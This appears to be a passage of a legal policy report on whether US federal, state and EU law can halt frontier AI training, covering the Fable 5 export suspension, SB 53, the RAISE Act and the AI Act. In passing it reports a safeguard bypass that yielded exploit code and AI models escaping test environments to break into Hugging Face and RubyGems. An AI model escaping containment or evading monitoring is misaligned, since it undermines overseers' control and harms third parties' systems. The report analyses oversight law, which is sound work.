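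The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 extended these export controls furthest. It capped chip exports by country and added to the control list the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A developer would have needed a licence to send those weights abroad, but could still have trained a model of any size in the United States and kept the weights there. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, saying it would have "stifled American innovation".

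Export law does apply within the United States through "deemed exports". Releasing controlled technology to a foreign national in the country counts as an export to that person's home country. Commerce can impose a licence requirement overnight, without public notice or comment, by sending a company an "is informed" letter. The president could have Commerce send the company in Texas a letter covering the half-trained model's weights. Foreign researchers without permanent residence would then lose access to the weights, but the Americans on the team could continue training the model.

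A separate rule requires Americans to get a licence before "supporting" the development of biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and it defines support very broadly. The government might claim that training a model able to help design a pathogen counts as support, but that would stretch the rule considerably, since the company is not working for anyone who is building a weapon.

### The suspension of Fable 5

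The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter against a frontier model in June 2026. On 9 June, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public, along with Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, offered to a small group of cyber defenders. On 12 June, the company was ordered to cut off both models for every foreign national, including those on its own staff, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

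Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew the models for everyone within hours. Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and access returned the next day. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) describes this as the first time the government had enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

The order followed a report from Amazon, whose researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software flaws. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that the bypass made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that several weaker models had found the same flaws and that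 every model the company tested could write the same exploit code. Anthropic ran these tests itself, and the government published no evidence that would let an outsider judge between the two accounts.

Commerce's legal argument was shaky. Its letter, which Bloomberg published on 16 June, cited a provision for interim controls on emerging technology and a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China, yet the order applied to foreigners from every country. The harder problem, according to Harvard Law Review, is that letting someone use a model may not be an export at all. A user sends a prompt and gets an answer, but never receives the weights. Commerce had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules, and had said that "potential access" to technology does not count as releasing it.

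The government's best reply is that a foreign laboratory could copy some of Fable's abilities by training a model on its answers, a process called distillation. But the deemed-export rule exempts finished programs, even though people can similarly work backward from them to the source code. In January the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many of its members thought existing law did not adequately cover it.

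No court decided the question. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued on 23 June to overturn the order but dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*.

The Fable order is the closest precedent for the Texas case. It resembles a halt power in that it bound a named company, took effect immediately and was backed by criminal penalties. But it lacked the published grounds and written explanation that a drug company gets with a clinical hold. It also stopped access to finished models but left Anthropic free to train new ones.

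The same letter would also work less well on training. It took Fable offline worldwide only because Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign. An employer can generally find out its employees' nationalities, so the company in Texas could comply by removing some staff from the project. This might slow the run badly if the team depends on foreign researchers. Rozenshtein warns that it might also remove people the company needs to fix the problem.

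The letter would be more useful as leverage. If the company in Texas also sells a popular model, Commerce could restrict that model and offer to lift the restriction once the company stops the training. The Fable dispute ended in a roughly similar bargain, though not over training. Anthropic built a new filter that it said blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases, and promised the government early access to future models and computing power for research.

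A government request may sometimes be enough. In the same month, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small set of approved customers at the government's request, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). A company that has seen a competitor lose its best product for 18 days has good reason to agree, whether or not the threatened order would hold up in court.

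### Consumer-protection and computer-crime law

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a ban on unfair and deceptive business practices. A practice can be unfair if it is likely to cause consumers substantial injury, and the FTC can ask a court for an injunction against a company that is about to break the law. To stop the Texas run, it would have to persuade a judge by tomorrow that training a model nobody can buy yet is likely to injure consumers, which would be difficult to prove in that time.

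The FTC has gone furthest in cases about data. In 2021 it made Everalbum, a photo-storage company that had misled its users, delete face-recognition models developed with their photos. If the company in Texas had deceived people about its training data, the commission could seek a similar remedy. But that remedy would depend on the deception, so it would not be available against an equally dangerous model trained on properly obtained data.

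The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main computer-crime statute, prohibits intentionally breaking into other people's computers. The model in Texas has only tried to leave its test environment, so there may be no crime yet. If it had reached someone else's systems, as OpenAI's models did at Hugging Face, prosecutors would still need to prove that a person intended the break-in, which might be hard if the staff believed the test was sealed. Executives who knew of one break-in and kept running the model in the same conditions would have a weaker defense. Even then, a prosecution punishes past conduct and can take years.

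### What the Constitution allows

A president might instead order the run to stop without relying on these statutes. Harry Truman tried something similar in April 1952, when he seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. In Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer, the Supreme Court ruled that he needed authority from Congress or the Constitution to do so.

Courts rely most on Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion, which says that a president's power is strongest when Congress has authorised an action, weakest when Congress has opposed it, and uncertain when Congress has been silent. Congress had considered giving presidents power to seize plants in labour disputes and decided against it, which counted against Truman. Members of Congress have introduced bills that would create a power to stop AI development, but none has passed. A judge could treat this as silence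 or, less favourably to the president, as a sign that the president does not yet have the power.

A president who relies on a statute faces the major questions doctrine. Courts applying it expect Congress to have clearly authorised any executive power of great economic or political importance. In the tariff case, three of the six justices in the majority relied on the doctrine, while the other three thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough to decide the case.

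An order to stop one training run is easier to defend in court than a national licensing system, because it affects less of the economy. The major questions doctrine may also have less force against the Defense Production Act, since, as Rozenshtein notes, Congress plainly meant that law to let presidents direct parts of the economy. But he adds that an order becomes harder to defend the further it departs from securing priority access to existing products, and an order to stop training is very different from that.

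The company could also claim that the order violates its freedom of speech. Courts have treated source code as protected speech since the disputes over encryption exports in the 1990s. In Junger v. Daley (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to communicate ideas. Another appeals court agreed in Universal City Studios v. Corley (2001) but allowed the government to restrict a program because of what it does when run.

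Model weights are harder to classify as protected expression than source code, which programmers write partly for other people to read, because nobody writes weights by hand or can read them for their meaning. However, a developer chooses what a model learns and which requests it refuses, and some lawyers compare these choices to an editor's. In Moody v. NetChoice (2024), the Supreme Court accepted that some algorithmic curation is protected expression, though several justices doubted how far the principle extends.

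The strength of the government's case would depend heavily on the president's reasons. If he stopped the Texas run because the model could break into computers, the government could argue that it was regulating what the model does. Its case would be much weaker if he had complained about the model's politics, or if the company could show that he was punishing it for criticism. After the Pentagon dispute, Anthropic would have more to support such a claim than most developers.

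A company facing criminal penalties would probably obey under protest and sue immediately. Rozenshtein expects a developer to do this if it receives an order under the Defense Production Act, and notes that a judge can sometimes grant a temporary restraining order within days. Court relief can also take longer. Truman seized the steel mills on 8 April 1952, and the government held them for nearly all of the time until the Supreme Court ruled against him on 2 June. An unlawful order could similarly stop the Texas run for weeks before the company won.

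## State laws in California, New York and Illinois

States have a general power to protect public health and safety, so their legislatures can write new laws for frontier AI, while a president has to find an existing statute that fits. California, New York and Illinois have passed such laws. Legislators in California and New York also passed a rule against releasing dangerous models, but both governors rejected it.

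### SB 1047, the vetoed bill

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024. The bill, reproduced in AGORA's online archive of AI laws as *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost above $100 million. Fine-tuning one of these models would have counted as making a new one if it took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027, a state agency could have changed both compute thresholds.

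Before training a model, a developer had to protect it against theft, write a safety protocol and be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training run and every copy of the model under the developer's control. The bill let the developer decide when to do this, but the protocol had to describe those conditions. Operators of large computing clusters also had to be able to cut off a customer's training.

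A separate clause barred a developer from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It also barred most uses inside the company, though not training or testing the model itself. A developer could not have used such a model to write code for its successor, for example.

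California's attorney general could have asked a court for an injunction against any violation. If a developer had started a run with no means of shutting it down, a judge could plausibly have ordered the developer to stop until it complied. This would have been slower than an FDA clinical hold, but closer to a halt power than anything the three states later enacted. For violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the fine could have reached 10 percent of the model's training compute cost, or 30 percent for a repeat violation. For the four-month run priced earlier at $580 million, the maximum fines would have been $58 million and $174 million.

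The technology industry lobbied hard against SB 1047, which would have set a de facto national standard, as Brice (2024) reported in *California’s governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected to using cost and compute to decide which models to regulate, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous and the bill could therefore give the public a "false sense of security". He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting and applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model.

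Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, replied that the governor had faulted the bill both for not going far enough and for going too far, according to TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill*. The two complaints are compatible, because a compute test can miss a dangerous small model and still burden harmless uses of a large one. But the complaint about going too far fits SB 1047 poorly, because a model that can help someone make a pathogen is dangerous even if most customers use it to summarise their email. Newsom thought a California-only approach might well be warranted if Congress did not act, and he did not claim that the state was overstepping.

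### SB 53

A year to the day after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) shows that the law kept the 10^26 threshold but also counts compute used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Its heaviest duties fall on "large frontier developers", whose revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. Newsom had criticised the compute test but accepted it once the duties attached to it were lighter.

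A large developer must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk, which is roughly the risk that a single incident causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. When it releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from models it uses internally, by default every three months. All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

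California's SB 53 sets a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation, which the attorney general can sue for. Legislators cut the maximum from $10 million, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. The law does not authorise anyone to order a halt to training or release, and the only injunctions it mentions protect whistleblowers.

The duty to follow a published framework comes closest to a limit on training. If a company's framework promises to halt any run in which the model tries to escape its test environment, and the company keeps training after such an attempt, it has broken the law. The fine equals about five hours' rent on 100,000 chips at the earlier price of $4.8 million a day. The company could also weaken its promise first, as long as it published the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Because SB 53 preserves remedies under other laws, an attorney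 general might ask a judge to enforce the framework under California's general law against unlawful business practices, though that would be a new use of both statutes.

The definition of a reportable incident leaves a large gap, because losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Nobody was hurt when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, so OpenAI might have had to report the break-in only if the models had deceived the company to get around its monitoring, in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. SB 1047 counted a model acting on its own outside a user's request as a reportable incident if this demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm.

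A second gap is that a start-up that has raised billions from investors but sells nothing has too little revenue to count as a large developer under SB 53, however large its training runs. The law still requires it to report incidents and publish basic facts about the models it releases, but the penalty clause applies only to large developers. SB 1047's threshold was based on training cost rather than revenue, so it would have covered such a company in full.

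### New York's bar on dangerous releases

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. The version it passed, printed in New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), prohibited a large developer from deploying a frontier model if this would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. "Deploy" included using the model inside the company, except for training and testing. The attorney general could seek an injunction and fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for a repeat violation. A judge could therefore have blocked a release, but the prohibition did not cover training.

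Governor Kathy Hochul opened negotiations with a near copy of SB 53, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) cites a person familiar with the talks who said her redraft dropped the ban on risky releases. Hochul signed the original act on 19 December 2025, after legislators had agreed to amend it, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. The amendments replaced the whole article with new text that does not contain the ban, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) confirms. Read literally, the original act was to take effect on the ninetieth day after signing, around 19 March, so the ban may have been in force for about a week. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

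Hochul wrote in a signing memorandum that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Her criticism was fair for the term "unreasonable risk". Courts often apply reasonableness standards, but usually after an accident. A developer would have had to judge the risk before release, with no agreed test for it. The legislature could have addressed this by directing a regulator to write the tests. The amended law creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services with the power to make rules, but it contains no deployment standard for the office to define.

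The final text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), uses the California law's compute and revenue thresholds and much of its wording. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, and the 24-hour rule for imminent danger is the same as California's. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

One clause does apply to training. A large developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model even partly in New York without filing a disclosure statement and paying a share of the office's costs. The statement requires little beyond the company's addresses, main owners and contact people, and the law gives no grounds for refusing it, so the requirement resembles a licence only in form. A company that trains without filing faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, after notice and a hearing. That adds about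 0.02 percent to the daily cost of the 100,000-chip run.

### Auditors in Illinois and California

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in July 2026. The law's definitions and thresholds closely follow those of California and New York, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Developers must report incidents to the state's emergency agency and attorney general within 72 hours, according to Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026).

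Illinois is the first state to require developers with over $500 million in revenue to hire an independent auditor every year. The law takes effect in January 2027 and the audits start in January 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). SB 1047 also included an audit requirement, as did New York's original bill, but New York legislators removed theirs before the bill passed, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

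An audit makes it harder for a company to ignore its own framework without being noticed. If the auditor finds that the company has ignored it, the attorney general gains evidence for a fine. LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, a summary of the bill as the legislature passed it, lists duties to publish, report and submit to audit, but no duty to stop training.

Two California measures of 2026, SB 813 and AB 1405, concern AI auditors. The original 2025 version of SB 813 would have let the state designate private bodies to certify developers, and AB 1405 would have created a public register of AI auditors. Better auditors would make audit reports more trustworthy, but neither proposal provides for an order to stop training.

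| Law or bill | Who has the heaviest duties | Incident report | Maximum penalty | Bars release at unreasonable risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | Developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in compute | 72 hours | 10% of compute cost, then 30% | Yes |
| RAISE Act as passed in 2025 | Developers of such models that have spent over $100 million on training compute | 72 hours | $10 million, then $30 million | Yes |
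| SB 53 | Developers above 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | 15 days | $1 million | No |
| RAISE Act as amended | Same as SB 53 | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million | No |
| SB 315 | Same as SB 53 | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million | No |

### The fight over preemption

Federal law can override state law, which lawyers call preemption. Trump wants Congress to preempt state AI laws, and on 11 December 2025 he signed an order to pressure the states in the meantime. AGORA's text of the *Executive Order on Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) directs the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list the most "onerous" of those laws. States with laws on the list could lose some federal broadband money. The order also directs the Federal Communications Commission to consider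 a national disclosure standard that would override conflicting state rules.

An executive order cannot cancel a state law, so the task force has to win in court. The order suggests arguing that state laws interfere with interstate commerce or conflict with existing federal regulations. The second argument is weak against the frontier laws because no federal regulation covers frontier training. The order also objects on free-speech grounds to laws that force companies to disclose information. That objection is probably a bigger threat to these three laws, which consist largely of disclosure duties.

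The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine named state AI laws as likely targets of a federal challenge, though Trump's order itself singles out only a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination. As of early December 2026, no court appears to have blocked any of the three frontier laws. New York Governor Hochul still signed the RAISE Act eight days after Trump signed the order, and Illinois followed in July.

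The administration argues that fifty different sets of rules would burden companies, especially start-ups, and that some states are in effect regulating the rest of the country. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) also describes an emerging patchwork. A developer operating in all three states will have to deal with two reporting deadlines and several agencies. But so far there are only three frontier laws, all built on one template, and their heaviest duties fall on companies that can easily afford the legal work. California and New York also allow their agencies to accept a federal incident-reporting rule in place of their own if it is at least as strict. California and Illinois apply the administration's argument to their own cities by barring them from writing frontier rules.

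The argument for keeping the state laws is that the federal government has no binding rules to replace them. Axios noted in *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) that New York and California were setting de facto national rules while Congress struggled to agree on any. Executive Order 14409 and the accord are both voluntary. If a court struck down the three state laws, the only remaining constraints on developers would be statutes written for other purposes and the developers' own promises.

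In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed a possible replacement, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, as a discussion draft with no legal force. One section is titled "Federalization of State laws regulating artificial intelligence model development", a description that fits the three frontier laws well. The draft also provides for safety disclosures, whistleblower protection and audits by licensed independent organisations.

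The draft is stricter than the state laws in some respects. It counts loss of control of a model as a critical safety incident even if nobody is hurt, so the Hugging Face breach would very likely have qualified. Auditors would have to judge whether a developer had reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh it, whereas SB 53 lets each company choose its own thresholds. The draft is weaker in defining a frontier developer as one with over $50 million in revenue, which would leave out a well-funded start-up with no sales.

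People who want a pause have their own reason to prefer federal law, because a company cannot escape it by moving to another state. But they would be worse off if Congress overrode state laws without giving anyone the power to stop a training run.

### Could one state pause training?

None of the three states has tried to pause AI training, but in 1976 California stopped approving new nuclear plants until the federal government had approved a way to dispose of their waste. The Supreme Court upheld this in Pacific Gas & Electric v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission (1983). Only the federal government could regulate radiation safety, but the Court accepted California's economic reason, that the plants might become expensive to run. No federal statute similarly bars states from regulating the safety of AI training, so a state could openly give safety as its reason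 for a pause, at least until Congress passed something like the Obernolte draft.

A state pause that treated local and outside companies alike would therefore have a fair chance in court. A developer could still raise the free-speech claim described in the previous section and, if it was training the model under a federal contract, could also object that the state was interfering with federal work. SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with such a contract.

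Moving a training run to another state would often be easier than suing over a pause. Developers regularly save copies of a model during training, so they could send a copy to the other state and continue if they had enough chips there. Finding 100,000 spare chips at short notice is difficult, so the move might take weeks or months. A developer that expected the pause would book a data centre elsewhere from the start. A California pause that covered only data centres in the state would not stop a run in Texas.

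Companies would find it harder to move their staff out of a state than their training runs. Newsom counted 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies in California, and their engineers can run a Texas data centre from San Francisco. New York's law already applies to models developed "in whole or in part" in the state. A California pause with similar wording could cover engineers who direct a training run from California, although the company would probably argue that the state was regulating a data centre in Texas.

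A state might also bar a company from selling there any model it had trained during the pause, wherever the training took place. Few developers would readily give up California's customers. California already bans the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers were kept in cramped pens, even if the farm is in another state, and the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to that ban in National Pork Producers Council v. Ross (2023). However, the justices disagreed about how to weigh such a law's burden on interstate commerce, and a ban on a leading AI model might affect far more businesses than a rule about pork. A sales ban also wouldn't cover a company that trained a model for internal use and never sold it.

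States could also act less directly, through their control over land and electricity. A state that refused to approve new data centres would limit where companies could carry out future training runs, but it would not stop runs already under way. The December order leaves some room for this because it instructs Trump's advisers not to propose overriding otherwise lawful state laws on AI data centres, apart from general permitting reforms.

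## The European Union's AI Act

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Act of 2024 has allowed the European Commission, the EU's executive, to require a developer to take a frontier model off the European market and to fine one that refuses. A Commission department called the AI Office handles enforcement. No American state has a comparable power. Lawyers disagree about whether the Commission can also act while a company is still training a model, because the Act treats models mainly as products for sale.

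### Duties above 10^25 operations

The strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", roughly a risk of serious harm across the EU from a model's unusually high capabilities. Under Article 51, any model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to have systemic risk unless its developer shows otherwise. The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, using criteria such as measured capabilities, number of users and access to tools, according to the Commission's question-and-answer page.

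Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a developer can contest this status in the two-week notice it must send the Commission, by arguing that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. If the Commission rejects the argument, the model keeps its status.

Article 55, which the law firm Hannes Snellman reproduces with the rest of its chapter, adds four duties. The developer must:

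- evaluate the model, including by attacking it in tests
- assess and reduce systemic risks, including those that come from developing it
- report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay
- protect the model and the hardware behind it from intruders

A voluntary code of practice fills in the details, and companies can sign it to help show that they comply. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed, according to Soares (2026) in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign.

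In that chapter, signatories commit to continue developing, selling or using a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. This commitment is the closest the European rules come to a duty to stop training. But each company writes and applies its own criteria for acceptable risk. A signatory that finds the risk too high can add safeguards and carry on without asking the Commission. Breaking the code is not in itself an offence, though it would weaken the company's evidence that it had met Article 55.

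### What the Commission can order

In an answer on its new powers, the European Commission says it prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" with developers. If these fail, it can formally request documents under Article 91, setting a deadline and warning of fines.

Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office may also evaluate the model itself, either because the documents are insufficient or to investigate a systemic risk. It must first consult a board of representatives from the member states. It can hire independent experts and request access to the model through an API (the interface through which other software uses a model) or to its source code. Before requesting access, it may ask the developer about internal testing and safeguards. Officials could thus gather evidence similar to what an FDA reviewer has before ordering a clinical hold.

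They have no equivalent of the hold itself. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission may request that a developer:

- comply with its basic duties, such as keeping technical documentation
- reduce a systemic risk, if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern"
- "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model"

The third power deals only with supply. The second is less clear, because Article 93 does not define mitigation measures or limit them to finished models. If an evaluation showed that a half-trained model kept trying to break out of its test environment, the Commission might argue that suspending the training would reduce the risk. The developer would reply that the legislators listed withdrawal and recall, and would also have listed a halt to training if they had wanted one. The process would be slow anyway, because the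 evaluation has to come first and Article 93 has no emergency procedure.

If a company offers during formal talks to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make that commitment binding. A promise to stop training until a problem is fixed might qualify, but the company would have to volunteer it.

Article 93 uses the word "request", but a developer that ignores one risks a fine under Article 101. The maximum is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) explains. The two are equal at a turnover of €500 million:

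€15 million ÷ 0.03 = €500 million

A start-up with no sales, which would escape the penalties in California's SB 53, could therefore still face a fine of €15 million.

### The research exclusion

Article 2(8), in the text reproduced by activeMind.legal, excludes from the Act "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before its release. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* points out that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models that companies use only for research and development before release. Taken literally, these provisions give the Commission no authority over a first pretraining run. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, reads Article 2(8) as excluding both pretraining and post-training, but is less certain about models that a company has begun to use internally.

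The Commission takes a much broader view. It told Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that the duties on systemic risk apply to a model "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". The Act partly supports this. The notice can come due before training ends, which suggests that some duties begin before release, and Article 55 also mentions risks from development.

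A company could answer that the notice rule still makes sense when it further trains a model already on sale. It could also read Article 55 as requiring it to have dealt with the risks of development by the time it releases the model. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, described the law in similar terms in The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*. On this reading, a company that wants European customers has to take precautions during training, but the Commission can't penalise it for failing to do so until it releases the model.

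The Act's recitals, its opening explanatory passages, do not resolve the question. Under one sentence of Recital 97, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. The next sentence excludes models used only for research, development and prototyping before release.

Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports a narrower claim by a Commission official, who said that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that they would apply if a model left its test environment and affected the EU market. A Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, similarly said that it could enforce the law from the testing phase onward if a loss of control affected the EU's internal market. If the Commission keeps to this position, it could act after an escape but could not intervene in a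 dangerous run while the model remained inside the company's data centre.

The narrower claim also has a weakness, because the exclusion ends when a company puts a model on the market or into service, and a model that escapes has not been sold to anyone. The Commission might point out that the exclusion, in Article 2(8), does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act defines such testing as something a developer does to gather data, which hardly describes an accidental escape.

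The Commission would have a better argument about models already on sale. If OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 Sol in Europe before the Hugging Face break-in, it could hardly claim that the exclusion still covered the model. The exclusion is a much stronger defence for the unreleased prototype that also took part in the break-in. Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that experts have no clear consensus on models still in testing.

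### A training run in Texas

Suppose a US company trains a model with 4.5 × 10^25 operations in Texas, using 100,000 of the chips from the earlier example. The run passes 10^25 operations on its third day and finishes after about 13 days.

The Act applies to an American company that intends to sell its model in Europe, because it binds anyone who puts a model on the EU market. If the company plans the training run and books the chips on 1 March, with training to start on 1 April, its notice is due by 15 March. If it decided on the run only on the day training began, the notice would be due about a day after the run ended.

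During training, the Commission expects the company to assess and reduce the risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents. The Commission could request documents and access to the half-trained model. The company could refuse under Article 2(8), and a court would take far longer than 13 days to rule. If the company cooperated and the tests went badly, the Commission could request safeguards and warn that it would keep the model out of Europe. A company that wanted European customers would probably comply, but it could instead finish the run and use the model only in the United States.

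Once the company releases the model in Europe, the Commission can have it withdrawn there. Article 2(8) covers only activity before release, so later training of the same model also falls under the Act. If the company has a turnover of €20 billion and ignores the Commission, it could be fined:

€20 billion × 0.03 = €600 million

That is about ten times the $62 million cost of renting the chips for the 13-day run at the price used earlier. But a withdrawal would cover only the European market, and the company could keep selling the model elsewhere.

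If the company never releases the model in Europe, it owes the Commission no notice, risk assessment or incident report for that model, because the Act's duties fall on "providers", meaning those who place a model on the EU market. Making a model available for free can count as a release, and so can building it into the company's own product and offering that product in Europe, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). A chatbot open to European users would therefore bring the model under the Act.

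The company could also keep the large model in Texas and distill it into a smaller one for Europe. Under the Commission's counting rules, the European model could stay below 10^25 operations, leaving the company with only basic duties for it, such as publishing a summary of its training data. The Commission could still designate the smaller model if it proved unusually capable, but this would give the Commission no power over the larger one.

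Regnier's position implies that the Act would apply if the Texas model broke into a European company's computers during a test. That would be a bold claim to make against a company with no models on the European market, since Articles 92 and 93 let the Commission act only on providers. European laws on computer crime or data protection might apply to the break-in, but the Commission would have no clear power to stop the run.

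### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission used its new powers within a month, sending information requests to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia by 26 August, Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. Some requests covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. Others went to developers that had not published summaries of their training data, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

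In September the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had not filed a formal report on a May incident in which its models left a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a site that distributes software. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* notes that the Act is unclear about how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it. According to Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, the Hugging Face break-in was reportable, but future incidents may not be.

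The Commission then turned to the summer's break-ins. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report of 14 October that the AI Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient. According to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*, officials wanted to know how many incidents there had been, whether any had affected European companies and how the two developers had changed their risk assessments. KultureGeek dates the developers' replies to 24 November.

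On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent the requests and was assessing the replies. The sources said the incidents could amount to a failure to assess risks properly during internal research. To argue this, the Commission would have to defend its view that Article 55 applies before release. It had not yet penalised either company.

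The AI Office had about 125 staff in October. Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead negotiator on the Act, thinks that is far too few. Officials also depend on access to the models, and it took them months to test Anthropic's Mythos after the US export-control orders. If American law forbids a company to share a model, the Commission may have trouble using its right to evaluate it. Etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is building secure test environments so it can examine models itself.

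### Objections and the Commission's answers

When Meta refused to sign the code in July 2025, its policy chief, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*, the Commission says signing reduces a company's burden and gives it more legal certainty. Kaplan's complaint has some merit for the commitment on unacceptable risk, which covers development even though Article 2(8) may exclude development from the Act. But a voluntary code can go beyond what the law requires, and Meta was free to decline. By August 2026, Meta was promising to work with the AI Office to keep compliance "practical, interoperable and genuinely useful", according to Axios' *Europe's AI Act gets real* (2026).

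Trump accuses the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies. In July, after the EU announced an €890 million fine against Google under a competition law, he said it was "robbing" them. The Commission has also sent requests under the AI Act to European and Asian companies, though the first formal proceedings would be against two American ones.

Other critics think the Act is too weak. Four members of the European Parliament, including Benifei, argue that the rules do not apply to research, testing or development and leave Europeans "unprotected". Pandit adds that a company ordered to restrict one model can say it has shut that model down and switched to another. Regnier maintains the rules are "fully fit for purpose". Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market, according to cash.ch's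 *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. Her remark does not cover a company that keeps such a system for its own use.

In September the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, proposed talks with the leading laboratories on how to "pace" the technology. The Act does not limit the size of training runs or how quickly models may advance, so any such limit would require either the laboratories' voluntary agreement or a new EU law.

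## The companies' own pauses, and the law Anthropic and OpenAI ask for

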